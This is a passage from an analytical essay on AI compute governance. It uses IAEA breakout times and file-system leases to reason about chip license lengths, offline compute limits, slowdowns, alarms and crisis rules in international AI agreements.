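The breakout time is how long a party needs, once it starts to cheat, to reach the capability an agreement forbids. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, estimates part of this time for each kind of material. This part, called the "conversion time", is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

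In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the agency wrote that detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time. It also set goals for how soon inspections should detect a sudden diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Pure, unirradiated compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
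| Either one in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The detection goals only loosely match the conversion times. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the one-month goal expired, although it would still have to assemble them. The IAEA may also accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Its 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times but describes detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon.

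Negotiators could use the same reasoning for an AI agreement. They would assume that a cheater already has the code, the data and a tested training method, so only the computing remains. An owner training a model from scratch would resemble a state with natural uranium. An owner with a strong pretrained model would be closer to a state with plutonium metal, and might need a much shorter license. But there is no agreed table of conversion times for AI, and any table would soon be out of date because algorithms keep improving.

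Gan estimates how fast such a limit could become outdated. In Gan's model of a pause between two rivals, the leader has to detect a secret advance and restart its own program before the follower catches up. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding chips. A rule requiring inspectors to detect violations within ten months would be adequate at first but too slow a year later. A fixed license length would also become too long, so an agreement would need dates for reviewing it.

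In Gan's example, both countries gain from cooperating until month 18.9 if they can respond to a violation immediately, but only until month 10.9 if the response takes two months. A lock could shorten that delay by stopping the cheater's chips without waiting for another government to decide what to do.

### Balancing renewals against delay

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) studies networks in which many computers keep copies of files from a central server. A computer with a lease on a file can use its copy without asking the server until the lease ends. If somebody wants to change the file, the server must get the leaseholder's approval or, if the leaseholder doesn't answer, wait for the lease to expire. Longer leases require fewer messages, but shorter ones limit how long an unreachable computer can delay a change. An issuer waiting for an unresponsive chip's license to expire is in much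 the same position as the server.

In their model, the share of checking messages that remains depends on how often a computer reads the file and how long the lease lasts. At the rate they measured, 0.864 reads per second, a ten-second lease gives:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.864 × 10) ≈ 10%

The ten-second lease therefore removes about 90% of these messages, which brings the server's total traffic within 5% of what it would be if leases never expired. A 30-second lease would remove only another 7% of the original messages but triple the longest wait.

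Lengthening a chip license also has diminishing returns, although the main drawback of a short license is that it may run out during an outage. In the earlier long-tailed model of 1,000 sites, chips that could run for one day without contact would stop at 113 sites a year. A second day would prevent 49 of those stops, but an eighth day would prevent fewer than two. Each extra day would still give a cheater with 100,000 H100-class chips another 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

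At air-gapped sites, renewals themselves also cost money. If a cheater starts just after a renewal, the license length that minimizes the combined cost of renewals and delay is:

best length = √(cost of one renewal ÷ (daily chance of needing to stop the chips × harm per day of delay))

Suppose a courier trip costs $10,000, the issuer has a 1% chance each year of needing to stop the site, and each day of delay does $100 million of harm. The best license length is then 1.9 days. If the harm were only $1 million a day, it would be 19 days. These inputs are invented, and nobody can estimate the harm precisely, but because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of harm that is wrong by a factor of 100 changes the license length by only a factor of ten.

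The comparison with file systems has limits. Gray and Cheriton assume that computers may crash or lose messages but don't deliberately misbehave, whereas a chip's owner might forge a license or slow a clock. A forbidden model could also do irreversible harm, unlike the brief nuisance of a delayed file change. It therefore seems sensible to use breakout time to set an upper limit, and to weigh drawbacks only among the schedules that stay below it.

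### A design with a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Suppose an agreement lets a cluster perform at most 10<sup>25</sup> operations without contact. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number as a threshold. According to Ansari, the act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more operations than that pose a systemic risk. The example cluster of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second in total, assuming 40% utilization:

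10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

If the chips run at full speed, they must halt within 2.9 days of losing contact. They could instead run at full speed for one day and then at a tenth of full speed for 14 more:

3.46 × 10<sup>24</sup> × (1 + 14 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

The cluster could then stay disconnected for 15 days and remain below the limit. The margin would cover a rise in utilization from 40% to 48%.

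The next table adds hourly reports and a 12-hour alarm grace.

| Time since last contact | What happens | Operations since last contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The chips miss a report | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 13 hours | The monitor starts investigating | 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 day | The chips slow to a tenth of full speed | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 4 days | The chips are still running slowly | 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
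| 15 days | The chips halt | 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The monitor has about two weeks between the alarm and the halt to find out what went wrong. If the chips ran at full speed until they halted, the monitor would have less than two and a half days.

The limit covers only work done without contact, so the reporting interval matters too. A cheater could start while connected and disconnect only when the issuer refused to renew. With daily reports and a day to assess each one, the cluster could do 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before the refusal, for a total of about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> including the work done after disconnecting. If the chips reported hourly and a program assessed each report within an hour, the total would be 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still below the limit.

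The design also depends on the slowdown working. O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how owners could get around such restrictions on current chips. An owner who restored full speed for all 15 days could perform 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To prevent this, each license could also limit a chip to 8.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in total, whatever its speed. An owner who defeated the slowdown would then use up the license in 2.4 days.

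### What the slowdown costs honest owners

The table compares the design with two alternatives. The costs are based on an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, and the last column uses the long-tailed outage model.

| Rule after losing contact | Lost rent in a 3-day outage | Lost rent in a 15-day outage | Sites, out of 1,000, that halt each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed for 2.9 days, then halt | $0.5 million | $58 million | 38 |
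| Full speed for 2 days, a tenth until day 10, then halt | $4.3 million | $59 million | 0.7 |
| Full speed for 1 day, a tenth until day 15, then halt | $8.6 million | $60 million | 0.04 |

The slowdown nearly eliminates complete halts, but it makes honest owners lose much more work in a three-day outage. In a 15-day outage, owners lose about the same amount of work under all three rules, because each lets the cluster do between 2.4 and 2.9 days' worth of full-speed work.

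An owner's preferred rule would depend on what the chips do. A training run at a tenth of full speed makes only 2.4 hours of progress a day, so its operator would probably save the model and wait. A government office or hospital that runs a model on its own network would gain more from the slowdown, because some requests would still get answers. If each license limited the number of operations, the issuer could let owners choose their own speed. An honest owner who expected a long outage could then run the chips slowly to make the allowance last. But a cheater could use it all in the first few days, which would take away most of the time the monitor had to investigate.

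### An early alarm and a late lock

The alarm can come much sooner than the lock because a false alarm may require only a phone call. In the long-tailed model, a 12-hour grace period before the alarm would produce 160 false alarms a year from 4,000 outages, or 4%. The IAEA also decides in advance what rate of false alarms it will accept. When it analyzes nuclear accounts, it usually keeps the chance of wrongly concluding that material is missing at 5% or less, to limit how many cases it has to investigate.

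A missed report doesn't show whether the chips are training a model, but the site's electricity use might. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a statistical test that caught most training runs within a day, even when the operator tried to disguise them. The best disguise still evaded the test after a day about one time in seven, but it required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. A cheater who used it throughout the 15 days would perform 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations but get only as much useful training as an undisguised run would get from 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The monitor would need a meter outside the owner's control, with its own connection.

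Early renewal can also provide a warning. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that countries making temporary commitments on their chips could promise to renew those commitments well before they expire. If one country failed to renew, the others would have time to respond while its old commitment still applied. Similarly, if an owner had to renew a 15-day license every day, a missed renewal would give about two weeks' notice before the license expired.

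Locking the chips long after the alarm is useful only if somebody can act on the alarm. A domestic regulator could send an inspector the same day, but a rival state might refuse entry for weeks. In that case, the early alarm might still help other countries prepare, but only the lock would stop the chips. An agreement might therefore allow a long grace period before the lock only at sites that admit inspectors soon after an alarm.

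### Tighter limits for larger clusters

A small cluster takes longer to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it could safely stay disconnected for longer.

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations at full speed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours |

Gray and Cheriton also let the server choose a different lease length for each client and file. Similarly, setting chips' renewal intervals by cluster size would spare universities and small companies most of the trouble of renewing, since a 1,000-chip cluster could renew once a month and stay far below the limit.

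However, an owner could divide 100,000 chips among ten sites and claim the 29-day limit for each. Each site would comply, but together they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations before halting. To prevent this, the issuer could base the limit on the owner's total number of chips. Each chip's license would then allow 10<sup>25</sup> operations divided by that total, or 10<sup>20</sup> operations for an owner with 100,000 chips. This would work for an honest company with many sites, but not for one that conceals its total by using shell companies or renting from several cloud providers. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track how many chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold. Providers would have to share those totals to catch a customer who used several of them.

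The chips could also check the size of their own cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that they would have to confirm that the cluster's outgoing connections were too slow for it to work as part of a larger one. A developer could still train separate parts of a model that hardly communicate, although according to the paper this would probably make the finished system less capable. Owners would also need to replace broken chips, and O'Gara and colleagues ask whether the list of chips allowed in a fixed group could be updated securely to permit this.

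Lenient limits for small clusters would also apply to the sites that are hardest for outsiders to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably detect data centers using more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. An undeclared group of 9,000-chip sites might therefore go unnoticed while each site had a month-long limit. Operators should probably have to prove who owns a small cluster before it qualifies for longer licenses.

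### Emergency extensions and crisis rules

The 15-day design leaves 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations unused, enough for an emergency extension of almost five days at a tenth of full speed. A 14-day extension would fit only if the chips slowed to about a thirtieth of full speed, which is enough for some essential services but almost useless for training.

The limit matters only if no signed meter reading can reach the issuer, even by courier or satellite. The issuer then has to decide whether the emergency is real. Aarne and Petrie note that a state's false claim of missing chips is plausible only if chips sometimes do go missing. Frequent outages would similarly make a cheater's false claim of an outage more plausible. An issuer could ask for evidence that the owner doesn't control, such as a fault report from the cable company.

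A crisis might call for stricter limits instead. Petrie suggested in 2024 that regulators could delay licenses broadly if they found very dangerous capabilities in an AI system, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that they consider the current level of risk at each renewal. But neither measure can cancel a license the chips already hold.

Suppose the issuer signs 15-day licenses in normal times and switches to one-day licenses when a crisis begins. Honest owners' chips receive the shorter licenses at their next renewal and discard the old ones. A cheater can disconnect and keep using the old license until day 15, so the new rule restricts cooperative owners almost at once and the cheater last. Gray and Cheriton's file server has the same problem if it loses its detailed records in a crash. It must then wait out the longest lease it might have granted before it can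 safely allow changes.

The issuer could require two permissions, one long and one short. *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* (Yin, Alvisi and colleagues) combines long leases on individual files with a short lease on a group of files. In tests based on web traffic, this reduced messages at the server by 40% compared with ordinary leases. A site could have a 15-day license for each chip and a one-day license for the whole site, and the chips would need both to run at full speed. In a crisis, the issuer would withhold the site license, and every chip would slow down within a day.

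This would save the issuer from signing a separate license for each chip every day, but with one-day permissions, an outage of more than a day would still slow the chips, just as a crisis would. An issuer that wants to be able to act within a day during a crisis has to accept one-day limits in quiet times as well.

Rival countries would also want to know which licenses were still valid. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that an issuer can easily prove it has signed a license by showing it, but would find it harder to prove that it has not signed one. Without that second kind of proof, a country that announced a pause could keep its own chips running on licenses its rivals had never seen.

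### Strict or lenient limits

The argument for strict limits is that dangerous training will probably need less computation over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects the size of a training run to become a less reliable guide to danger, partly because later training and heavy use of an existing model can also create risks. If a safe limit fell from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the example cluster would have to halt within seven hours instead of 2.9 days. An issuer that started with short licenses could lengthen them at the next renewal, but if it started with long ones, it would have to wait for them to expire before shorter ones fully applied.

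Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, rather than lower it, because the computation used to train leading models is growing rapidly. If the offline limit rose by the same factor, the cluster could run at full speed for 29 days. Raising the threshold may be reasonable for a law that requires paperwork, since it exempts models that have become ordinary, but a limit meant to prevent a dangerous capability has to fall if that capability takes less computation to reach.

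Strict limits would do little, however, if a cheater could use chips that need no license. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 29 days, no matter how short everyone else's licenses were. A seven-hour limit would halt chips at 288 of the 1,000 sites each year in the long-tailed model, compared with 38 under the 2.9-day limit. Strict licenses would be more useful once most chips had the locks. Koopmanschap and Barten think regulators could track new chips from the factory, because few companies make them, but the older chips would remain a problem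 for years.

Supporters of lenient limits can argue that an agreement only has to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance within 12 months is enough to deter it at the start of a pause. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* summarizes another model, in which an agreement holds even if a cheater would have up to a 75% chance of winning the race. That model assumes both sides see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and neither thinks victory would be more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. In either case, licenses could last for weeks, which would prevent most accidental halts and make air-gapped sites much easier to run.

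But deterrence can fail, and then lenient limits offer little protection. In Gan's example, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. Both models also depend on how much governments value winning, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to base those values on. Locks could lower the cheater's chance of success without more inspectors, but only if the licenses ran out before the forbidden training finished. With 30-day licenses, the example cluster could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations before it halted, ten times the limit in the 15-day design.
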